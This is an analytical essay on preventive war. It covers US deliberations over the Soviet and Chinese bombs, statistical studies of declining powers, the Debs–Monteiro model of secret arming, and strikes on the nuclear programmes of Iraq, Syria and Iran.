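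President Eisenhower had a stronger military case for attacking than Truman had. In 1953 the United States had a very large lead in bombers and bombs, but the Soviets had just tested a thermonuclear device. That September, Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum to his secretary of state whether the cost of an endless arms race might one day give the United States a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested considering whether to provoke a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became real. Eisenhower ruled this out in a policy paper at the end of the year. Earlier, he had asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government.

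The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that the shifting nuclear balance influenced American policy more than these public rejections suggest. In his account, American officials were cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when they thought the United States was weak, and more willing to escalate the Korean War once rearmament had restored its lead. Fear of decline can therefore make a government take more risks without leading to an attack, and a count of attacks will miss that effect.

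### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

China was not about to overtake the United States, but American officials worried that a Chinese bomb would frighten its neighbours into accommodating Beijing, make it harder for the United States to intervene in Asia, and encourage other countries to build bombs. In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy believed a nuclear China would upset world politics to an intolerable degree.

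Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban. These ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air attacks and a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay wrote in the covering memorandum that open military force was unrealistic, because China might retaliate and might not keep an agreement it signed under duress. The Chiefs thought an attack would be much safer with Soviet cooperation.

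Kennedy tried to get that cooperation. In July he instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that a China with nuclear weapons would become more restrained, since whoever lacked them shouted the loudest.

In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack instead.

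Bundy later dismissed this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The contingency plans show that it went beyond talk, but there is no evidence that Kennedy decided to attack, and historians still disagree about what he meant by "action".

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that his colleagues had exaggerated the shift in power. In an October 1963 study, he predicted that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because the United States could destroy China and China could not reach the United States. He expected China's leaders to want the weapon mainly to deter an attack on their territory. In later papers he added that a strike on China's nuclear facilities would do serious political damage, might miss some of them, and would leave China able to rebuild them.

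At the decisive meeting on 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone, though they still hoped for joint action with the Soviet Union, according to Bundy's record (National Security Archive, 2001). Johnson was in the middle of an election campaign and wanted no confrontation. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

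An attack might have failed by hitting the wrong plant. American analysts had assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts had seen but thought too small to make weapons-grade material.

Robert Johnson's forecast has held up better than Kennedy's, but not everyone in the government accepted it at the time. In December 1964 George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, questioned the reasoning in Johnson's studies and argued that even a small Chinese arsenal could be very destructive.

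### MacDonald and Parent's count

Four cases chosen because they were peaceful cannot show how often rising rivals are left alone, and neither can a list of wars. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's *Graceful Decline?* (2011) takes the better approach of defining decline first and then looking at what each declining state did. It finds eighteen cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870, each beginning when a great power loses a place in the ranking of great powers by GDP and does not regain it for at least five years.

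The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* reports that eleven to fifteen of the eighteen states chose retrenchment (61 to 83 percent). War broke out close to the change of rank in one to four cases (6 to 22 percent). Six of the fifteen possible retrenchers later regained their rank, and none of the other three states did.

Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Over five years their armed forces shrank by 0.8 percent, while those of other great powers grew by 2.1 percent. Their military spending rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the others. On average, declining states only slowed the growth of their military budgets, though MacDonald and Parent describe this as cutting them.

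Their book, *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), uses a revised list of sixteen cases to examine how the depth of decline affects a state's response. A decline is shallow if the state's share of all great powers' GDP falls by less than two percentage points in five years, and deep if it falls by more than four. States in shallow decline mostly make changes at home, such as reforming the army. States in deeper decline also reduce their commitments abroad. MacDonald and Parent think preventive war seldom makes sense at either extreme, because a shallow decline is not threatening enough to justify one and a deep decline usually has domestic causes that a war can't fix.

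Allison, by contrast, finds twelve wars in sixteen rivalries, and Lynch and Hoffman (2020) conclude from earlier studies that the vast majority of great-power transitions since 1500 involved a war. Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. Allison follows a rivalry for decades and records a war if one happens at any point, while MacDonald and Parent look only at the period around a change of rank. They also include states that fell within the lower ranks, which may not have alarmed anyone.

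Their figure of one to four wars is also an upper limit on the number of preventive attacks, since the rising side may have started some of the wars. The figure is imprecise because there are only eighteen cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is almost zero to 27 percent if the right number is one, and 6 to 48 percent if it is four.

### Objections to the count

Zelikow agrees with MacDonald and Parent's general conclusion but objects to using GDP to identify decline. Their list of declines includes no American or Chinese cases, despite American debates about decline in the 1970s and the economic disaster of China's Great Leap Forward, during which China became more aggressive and attacked India. The list also omits Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. MacDonald and Parent reply that GDP is objective and that other measures do not work across different times and places.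 Zelikow would prefer a list of occasions when a country seriously debated its own decline, which is closer to what the theory of preventive war requires.

GDP rankings would also miss Japan's fear in 1941, since Japan had no rank to lose to an economy five times its size. Adding Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as declines that ended in war would give three to six wars in twenty cases. But a count that includes them should also include the American responses to the Soviet and Chinese nuclear bombs, which did not lead to war. That makes three to six wars in twenty-two cases, or 14 to 27 percent. The rate changes little if the same rule is used to add cases that ended in war and cases that did not.

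The five-year requirement creates a subtler bias, because it makes the method most likely to leave out the preventive wars that worked. If a state foresees its decline, attacks and wins, its rival may never overtake it, and the case will not enter the list.

Another objection, from Defense One, is that a few countries dominate the data. In the book's sixteen cases, Britain is the declining power six times and Germany the rising power eight times, so the results may partly reflect how those two countries behaved. The magazine also questions whether losing first place is comparable to falling from third to fifth, because only the leading power can set the rules.

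In a review of the book, *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, Ma Xiangbo (马, 2020) complains that the book explains which form of retrenchment a state chooses far better than why it retrenches instead of attacking. Two of the sixteen states, Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987, were unusually belligerent for declining powers, though neither started a preventive war. Only three of the sixteen cases date from after 1945, and the book's six detailed studies all predate the Second World War.

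The evidence that retrenchment helps a state recover is also weak. If six of the eighteen states had recovered by luck, there would still be a 27 percent chance that none of the three that did not retrench would be among them.

### Do democracies hold back?

The declining party was a democracy in all four of the cases above, so they can't show whether a dictatorship would also have left its rival alone. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that it often would not. He claimed that no democracy has started a preventive war against an opponent of comparable strength. Voters bear the burden of a major war and are reluctant to support one that responds to a forecast instead of an attack. A war against a weak opponent is less of a burden, so it is easier to persuade voters to support it.

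Schweller expected democracies to accommodate a rising democracy, as Britain had done with the United States, and to arm or form alliances against a rising dictatorship. He did not claim that dictatorships always attack. In 1866, for example, Napoleon III's France did not intervene when Prussia defeated Austria and took control of northern Germany.

Levy and Joseph Gochal (2001) offered Israel's 1956 war against Egypt as a counterexample. In September 1955 Egypt announced that it was buying Soviet-made arms from Czechoslovakia, including jet aircraft and large numbers of tanks. Israeli leaders expected the Egyptian army to be much more dangerous once it had learned to use the new weapons. Moshe Dayan, the chief of staff, wanted to fight early. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, proposed a limited attack to the cabinet that winter, but ministers rejected it.

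Israel's fear of Egypt was strongest in late 1955, when Israel had no ally, but it did not go to war then. It attacked on 29 October 1956, after France had begun to supply it with modern weapons and France and Britain had agreed to join the war. Egypt was not a weak opponent, since it had more than ten times Israel's population. The French weapons had reduced the threat from Egypt, but they had also improved Israel's chance of winning, and French and British support had lowered the risk. The delay shows why Levy hesitates to call the attack simply a preventive war.

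*Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (Levy 2008) revisits Schweller's claim. Besides Israel's 1956 war, its examples of democracies taking or considering preventive action are Israel's later strikes on nuclear reactors and the American debate in 1994 about striking North Korea. Schweller could answer that these later cases involved limited strikes or weaker opponents. That answer does not work for 1956, but one war by a small state with two powerful allies is a narrow basis for judging how a democratic great power would behave.

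Even the weaker claim that democracies are less likely to attack is hard to confirm. MacDonald and Parent find that democracies and other states retrench about equally often, though according to Defense One, data with so many British cases may not settle the matter. Dictatorships have also decided against attacking. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites, much as Harriman had sounded out Khrushchev in 1963, but neither the Soviet Union nor the United States attacked.

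### Arming, allying, conceding and waiting

A declining state with a large economy can outspend its rival, as the United States did after 1950. This response is the least compatible with retrenchment and can start another arms race, but it keeps the state's options open. Levy also lists covert action and economic revival as ways to stop a power shift without open war.

States that can't compete alone look for allies. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, which let it concentrate on Germany. In MacDonald and Parent's data, great powers signed an average of 1.75 new alliance agreements in five years, while those in steep decline averaged 3.6. But allies have to be available and strong enough. France in the 1920s could not build a coalition able to contain Germany, and Ma Xiangbo considers the result a major failure of retrenchment.

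Concessions work when the rising state wants a limited number of things. Britain could give the United States the canal and the Alaskan border without making itself much more vulnerable, and the Americans did not then demand Canada. The same approach failed with Hitler at Munich in 1938, when Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to give up its fortified border region. Germany took Prague six months later. A declining state may have to concede before it knows whether its rival's aims are limited.

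Waiting is the best choice for a state that expects to recover, but it is dangerous for one that only hopes to. Russia expected to recover after its defeat by Japan in 1905. It pulled back in East Asia, settled with Britain and rebuilt its finances and army. By Zelikow's account, its national income reached 97 percent of Britain's and its recovery astonished the rest of Europe. The recovery also made German generals start counting the years to 1917.

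## Iraq and the problem of hidden weapons programmes

Those German generals were frightened partly by the growth of Russia's population and industry, which the tsar's ministers could hardly have stopped even if they had wanted to. But Russia chose to enlarge its army and build new railways, and a government may reverse such choices if its rivals make the consequences bad enough. In most models of preventive war, the balance of power changes by itself and neither side can do anything about it except fight. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro of Yale worked out what happens when the rising party has to choose to rise.

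### Where large shifts in power come from

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) distinguish exogenous shifts in power, which come from outside forces such as economic growth, from endogenous ones, which a state causes by investing in its armed forces. They argue that most large, rapid shifts are endogenous.

When a state adds soldiers and military spending, its chance of winning a war doesn't necessarily rise in proportion. A state can also choose to shift the balance of power by building its first nuclear bomb, which may matter more than any number of new divisions.

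### Why visible arming need not lead to war

The model's two players are a target that can invest in weapons and a stronger state that would lose bargaining power if the target did so. The target is the potential rising party, and the stronger state fears decline.

The target first decides whether to invest in weapons. If it invests, it bears the cost immediately but gets the weapons one period later, which gives the stronger state time to act. The stronger state can't observe the decision directly, but it receives a signal. If the target is arming, the signal shows this clearly with a fixed probability and is otherwise inconclusive. If the target is not arming, the signal is always inconclusive in the simplest version of the model. The stronger state then either attacks, which ends any programme before the weapons arrive, or proposes a division of what the two are disputing. If the weapons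 do arrive, it has to offer the target more in the next period.

Suppose the stronger state always sees when its target invests in weapons. If the weapons would harm it more than a war would, it will attack as soon as it sees the investment. The target knows this, so it does not invest. If the weapons would harm the stronger state less than a war would, it will tolerate them and offer the target better terms. Neither case ends in war, however large the shift in power. In Powell's model, a large enough shift causes war because the declining party has no other way to stop it. When the investment is visible, a larger shift instead makes the threat of attack more believable, and the threat alone deters the target from investing.

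Peace can also survive some secrecy. If the stronger state attacks only when the signal is clear, arming pays only when it goes unseen. The target will therefore refrain as long as

*u* × *b* ≤ *k*

where *u* is the chance that the investment goes unseen, *b* is its military benefit (discounted, because it comes a period later) and *k* is the cost of investing. Suppose the weapons would win the target another 0.4 of a prize worth 1, and would cost it 0.1. The chance of going unseen must then be no more than 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 25 percent, so peace requires at least a 75 percent chance of detection. If the benefit were 0.8, the chance of detection would have to be at least 87.5 percent. The more useful a weapon is, the better the stronger state's intelligence has to be.

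The condition assumes that a target caught arming loses its investment but is otherwise no worse off than if it had never armed. A lower chance of detection would be enough to deter a ruler who expected an attack to end in exile or execution.

### Secret arming and mistaken attacks

When the condition fails, and an attack would still harm the stronger state less than the weapons would, the only stable outcome is one in which the target sometimes arms and the stronger state sometimes attacks without clear evidence. If the stronger state never attacked on an unclear signal, the target would arm in secret. If it always did, the target would gain nothing by arming and would stop, making the attacks pointless.

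Using the same figures, suppose the chance of detection is only 50 percent, and that attacking a target that is not arming leaves the stronger state 0.1 worse off than peace would. The stronger state will then attack in half of the cases where the signal is unclear. A target that arms therefore has a one-in-four chance of escaping both detection and attack, and a quarter of 0.4 is 0.1, which equals the cost of arming. The target will arm 40 percent of the time, so one in four targets with an unclear signal will be arming. At that proportion, the stronger state is indifferent between attacking and waiting.

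The second column of figures repeats the calculation for an attack that costs half as much.

| What happens | Attack costs 0.10 | Attack costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Target arms; stronger state sees it and attacks | 20% | 11% |
| Target arms unseen; stronger state attacks anyway | 10% | 6% |
| Target arms unseen and gets its weapons | 10% | 6% |
| Target does not arm; stronger state attacks | 30% | 39% |
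| Target does not arm; peace | 30% | 39% |

Half of all attacks hit a target that was not arming when the attacker's losses from war are 0.10, and the share rises to 70 percent when they are 0.05. A state that can remove a large threat with small losses needs less evidence before it attacks, so it is wrong more often. The overall rate of attack falls slightly, from 60 to 56 percent, because the target arms less often. Larger losses have a bigger effect, and in this example a state that would lose more than 0.4 from war would never attack.

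Worse intelligence also leads to more attacks without clear evidence. With an attack cost of 0.1, the stronger state attacks after 17 percent of unclear signals when the chance of detection is 70 percent, and after 67 percent when it is 25 percent.

Debs and Monteiro call such attacks "mistaken" rather than accidental, because the attacker means to go to war but has the wrong target. Their result conflicts with one of Levy's hypotheses, that a state far stronger than its opponent feels less urgency to strike. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a far stronger state loses little by attacking, so it is more willing to attack a weak one on doubtful evidence.

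Uncertainty can make war less likely. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and they fight less than the standard models predict. But that model deals with uncertainty about how far the balance of power will shift, while Debs and Monteiro's deals with uncertainty about whether a rival is arming in secret. A state may reasonably wait to see how fast a neighbour's economy grows, but waiting to find out whether the neighbour is building a nuclear weapon is more dangerous, because it might have one by the time the answer is clear.

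### Osirak, a reactor under constant watch

Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971, out of fear of an Israeli arsenal. According to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

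Before bombing the reactor, Israel tried and failed to persuade France and the United States to stop the project, and in 1979 its agents damaged the reactor core as it waited in a French port, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

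Osirak was very visible for a nuclear programme. French technicians worked there all the time and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were due every two to four weeks. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and using extra fuel, which had to come from France. If the chance of detection was as high as this suggests, Debs and Monteiro's condition was probably met, and Israel could have waited for a clear signal.

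Israeli leaders had some reason to doubt this. Iran bombed the site in September 1980, at the start of its war with Iraq, and Iraq then kept international inspectors out for several months. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a State Department cable from that October, which asked Paris whether French officials were still at the site and had access to the fuel. Detection would also have helped Israel only if someone acted on it, and France had the power to cut off the fuel.

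Menachem Begin's government argued that it had to strike before the reactor was running, because bombing it later could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. In the model, the downside of an attack is the same whenever the evidence comes in. Israeli leaders expected the downside to grow sharply within months, which gave them a reason to act on an unclear signal even if a clear one was likely to follow.

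Israel may also have overestimated the shift in power. It thought the reactor could produce about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, while France thought about 4, the Iraqis themselves about 2 and the CIA about 1. Even an advanced bomb design needs about 5. Iraq could therefore have had enough for a bomb in well under a year on the Israeli estimate, but only after five years on the CIA's. The CIA added that Iraq could make far more by surrounding the core with uranium, but would find this hard to hide.

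### Did the raid slow Iraq down?

For two decades many Western officials regarded the raid as a success because Iraq had no bomb when the United States fought it in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett makes the most careful argument for this view. He says that when Israel destroyed the reactor, it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which proved too difficult. Reiter replies that Osirak would not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991 even without the raid. Inspectors would probably have caught any diversion of plutonium, and Iraqi scientists had not yet solved other problems, such as making the explosive lenses that set off a bomb.

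Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Her Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak, but wanted the know-how it would need if it later obtained a more suitable reactor free of inspections. If so, Israel misjudged Iraq's plans for the reactor but had some reason to fear its longer-term intentions.

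Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979. Jafar later ran the secret programme. According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase for both. These figures are rough, and much of the inside detail comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose reliability other insiders dispute.

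The raid probably made Saddam more determined, but it is harder to show that it brought him closer to a bomb. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which was reason enough to want one. Hamza says that in December 1979, eighteen months before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Reiter himself allows that, without the raid, effective inspections at Osirak might still have driven Iraq to a secret programme, though probably later.

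It is clearer that the attack on Osirak made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to see. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught them how to disperse and disguise factories. In Debs and Monteiro's simplest model, an attack ends the weapons programme, but this one replaced a programme that foreigners watched every day with one that they mostly failed to notice for ten years. After the 1991 war, inspectors found a much larger effort than Western governments had expected. Those governments then had good reason to trust their own intelligence less the next time Iraq claimed to have no programme.

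### The invasion of 2003

After 1991 the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq did so, but destroyed many in secret and kept poor records. Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002, under threat of war. Their reports were ambiguous. American and British forces invaded on 20 March 2003, and the search afterwards found no active weapons programme.

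Debs and Monteiro argue that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have made Saddam safe from any attempt to overthrow him. A war against a non-nuclear Iraq seemed likely to do the United States little harm by comparison, given how easily it had won in 1991. In their view, the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the timing. The attacks made American leaders doubt that their intelligence services would notice a danger in time, although they revealed nothing new about Iraq's weapons programmes. They also made the consequences of missing a danger seem worse, since Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. In the model, both changes favour attacking on weak evidence.

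Debs and Monteiro connect this with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice-President Dick Cheney, which held that the United States should treat some very unlikely threats as if they were certain. In the model, the stronger state should attack when the probability that the target is arming, multiplied by the harm the weapons would do to the stronger state, is greater than the harm it would suffer from attacking. Attacking at a probability of 1 percent therefore assumes that the weapons would do it more than a hundred times as much harm as the war.

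North Korea, unlike Iraq, did have a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not attack it. North Korea could have done terrible damage to South Korea with conventional weapons, so a war would have been far more destructive. That threat also gave the United States few military options even before North Korea had a bomb, so the United States would lose less when North Korea got one. The comparison fits the model well, but it is more an illustration than a test, because Debs and Monteiro developed the theory with Iraq in mind and say that it does not predict particular wars.

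### Lake's objection and the reply

David Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, agrees that Iraq's inability to bind itself not to build such weapons was central to the war, but doubts that the rest of what led to it was rational. He argues that leaders in Washington and Baghdad formed "self-deluding beliefs and expectations", and that bargaining theory leaves out the cost of governing Iraq after the war and the influence of domestic interest groups. He also points out that hidden information and broken promises are constant features of world politics, so they can't by themselves explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not some other country. He concludes that the study of war needs a new behavioural theory.

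Lake later added that everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. If that is true, the unclear signal did not cause the war, because American leaders thought the signal was clear. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, reply that officials were not certain Iraq was arming, but could not rule it out or be sure of catching a later attempt in time. They say that misperceptions belong in a description of the war but were not necessary for it. They also answer the point about constant features by arguing that the severity of an information problem varies, and that this one became worse after 2001.

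The record gives each side some support. Cheney said in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, which include chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Most American intelligence agencies also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. There was more doubt about the nuclear programme, on which Debs and Monteiro's argument depends, than about the rest. But analysts also mistook aluminium rocket tubes for centrifuge parts, and the simplest version of the model doesn't allow for this kind of false alarm. In that version, the stronger state can miss a real programme but can't detect one that doesn't exist.

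Lake's point about the cost of governing Iraq is harder to answer. The occupation lasted until 2011 and led to the deaths of nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. According to a comment in Washington Monthly, occupying and democratising the country was also part of the plan from the start, which a theory about stopping a weapons programme does not explain. The model can accommodate leaders who underestimate the cost of war, since they will attack on weaker evidence. But the explanation would then depend largely on that underestimate, and the model does not explain why leaders made it. Debs and Monteiro similarly concede that their framework can't explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much.

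Debs and Monteiro explain better than Lake how commitment and information problems are related. Lake treats the war as a commitment problem and describes their explanation as an information problem. They answer that when a state chooses to shift the balance of power by arming, a commitment problem can cause war only if information is also poor. If the United States could have seen everything Iraq was doing, Iraq's inability to make a credible promise not to arm would not have mattered, because the threat of attack would have deterred it from arming.

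### Could Iraq have proved its innocence?

William Spaniel accepts much of this theory but denies that poor information caused the war. By mid-February 2003 the United States had 100,000 troops in Kuwait, and Saddam could see that the threat was real. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, later recalled that Iraqi officials had become "almost frantic" as they tried to provide material and find people to interview. Spaniel argues that if the United States had mainly lacked information, this was the time to negotiate, but the Bush administration went ahead with the invasion.

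Spaniel also thinks a declining state can often persuade its rival not to arm by offering concessions. In the earlier example, even if arming is completely invisible, it is worth only 0.3 to the target (a gain of 0.4 minus a cost of 0.1), so a concession worth 0.3 would remove the reason to arm. The stronger state would rather attack, because it would lose only 0.1 by doing so. But inspections make arming more expensive by closing off the cheapest places to do it. If they raise the cost of arming from 0.1 to more than 0.3, the necessary concession falls below 0.1, which is less than the stronger state would lose in a war. Inspections can therefore prevent war even if they never show for certain whether the target is arming.

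Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix wrote those words in a memoir, and that his reports to the United Nations stayed ambiguous until the war. They add that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, its fear of failing to detect a future one might still have caused war. This defends their theory but also creates a problem for it. In their model, a threat of attack keeps the peace because a target that does not arm can usually expect to be left alone. If no evidence Iraq could offer would have satisfied Washington, Iraq had little reason to cooperate, and better intelligence about its laboratories in 2003 would not have prevented the war.

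Iraq's leaders also had trouble telling the truth convincingly. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes a government that had lied about its weapons for years and could find no good way to stop. Both further disclosure and continued denial made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted. Saddam's subordinates made matters worse by not always carrying out his orders. Debs and Monteiro accept that he may have wanted Iran, Israel and his domestic enemies to remain unsure what he had. But they doubt that this explains why war came in 2003, because he had been addressing those audiences for more than a decade. In the simplest model, an innocent target cannot make its unclear signal any clearer, but Iraq's signal was unclear partly because of what its own government had done.

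Scholars still disagree about whether the war was preventive. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove the combined threat of Iraqi weapons and terrorist links, and a hegemony school, which holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. The war counts as a preventive attack if the security school is right, but probably not if the hegemony school is. Even if it counts, a study that identified rising states by their actual capabilities would miss it, because Iraq was not becoming stronger.

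## Attacks on nuclear programmes and the wars with Iran of 2025 and 2026

Iraq was one of more than two dozen states that have at some time run a nuclear programme with a military side. A list of those programmes is better for estimating the base rate of preventive attacks than any list of rising powers, because it is short and nearly complete. Rivals can also see that a first bomb will shift power sharply, and a raid on a reactor is easier to recognise than a war started out of fear of decline.

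### What Fuhrmann and Kreps counted

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without the bomb. They count an attack if a government tried to delay the bomb by using force against facilities linked to a weapons programme. They count serious consideration if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised force that never reached the facilities, asked another state to join an attack, or argued for one in private. They do not count contingency plans drawn up by staff officers.

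Most of the attacks on nuclear programmes took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists them. British commandos targeted a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombers attacked it the next year. Iran slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr from 1984, and the United States bombed many Iraqi sites in 1991. There were sixteen attacks in all up to 2007. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), by Fuhrmann and Kreps, classed only two as peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

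Wartime attacks are weak evidence about preventive motives. Iraq hit Bushehr as part of a campaign against Iranian industry and would probably have bombed such a large power plant even if it had not been nuclear. A government already at war risks little more by adding a reactor to its targets. American missile strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1993 and 1998 are harder to classify, because they came after the Gulf War but enforced the terms that had ended it. Counting both as peacetime attacks would raise the total from two to four without adding a country to the list of targets.

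A state was more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if it had a history of violent conflict with the programme's owner, if the owner's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had opposed foreign-policy interests. The estimate for past conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and a later team reproduced it using Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. If this is a logistic coefficient, past conflict multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to more than 120. Because there were so few attacks, the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

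The finding about autocracy is also less clear than it looks. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, while the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India were not attacked. But the first three were allies of the United States, and no state able to bomb them had much reason to. Fuhrmann and Kreps think fears of "irresponsible" autocrats tend to be overblown, but those fears still influence governments considering an attack.

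Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, but leaders' own accounts suggest otherwise. According to Fuhrmann, India decided against attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials expected condemnation, and the United States decided against attacking North Korea in 1994 partly because a war would have been too destructive. Perhaps these worries seldom stop a government from discussing an attack but do stop it from ordering one. There are too few cases to test the two effects separately.

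### Syria in 2007 and the count to 2026

Syria secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the mission would be militarily simple but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Israel destroyed the reactor that September, before it had started up.

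Syria did not retaliate, and few governments complained about the raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had been there. There is no public evidence that it built another reactor, though the civil war that began in 2011 may explain this as well as the raid does. Israel and the United States had much the same evidence but reached different decisions. This fits Debs and Monteiro's hidden-investment model, because a Syrian bomb would have harmed Israel far more than the United States, and Israel therefore needed less proof to strike.

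The table lists nuclear programmes that a rival attacked, or seriously considered attacking, outside an ongoing war. It mostly follows Fuhrmann's cases, with the information on Iran updated.

| Programme | Rivals that attacked or considered it | Peacetime attack | Obtained the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States, 1963–64 | None | Yes |
| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | None | Yes |
| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | None | Yes |
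| India | Pakistan, 1984 | None | Yes |
| Pakistan | India, 1982–87 | None | Yes |
| North Korea | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 | None | Yes |
| Iraq | Israel, 1977–81 | 1981 | No |
| Syria | Israel, 2007 | 2007 | No |
| Iran | Israel and the United States | 2025 and 2026 | Not as far as is known |

Rivals attacked three of these nine programmes. Some of the others were nearly attacked. Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a raid on Kahuta and called it off at the last minute. So when a government seriously considered attacking a programme, an attack followed roughly a third of the time. This estimate may be too high, since historians are more likely to hear about a discussion that ended in an attack.

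The rate for all programmes must also count those that nobody thought of bombing. The case lists for Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* (2016) name 26 states that explored or pursued nuclear weapons. The appendix to Monteiro and Debs's *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) adds Argentina, and including Syria brings the total to 28. Three of the 28 were attacked in peacetime, or 11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 percent. Other lists give similar rates. Jo and Gartzke's, for example, leaves out Australia and Egypt, which would give three in 26, or 12 percent. Including wartime attacks adds Nazi Germany to both the total and the number attacked, which makes the rate four in 29, or 14 percent.

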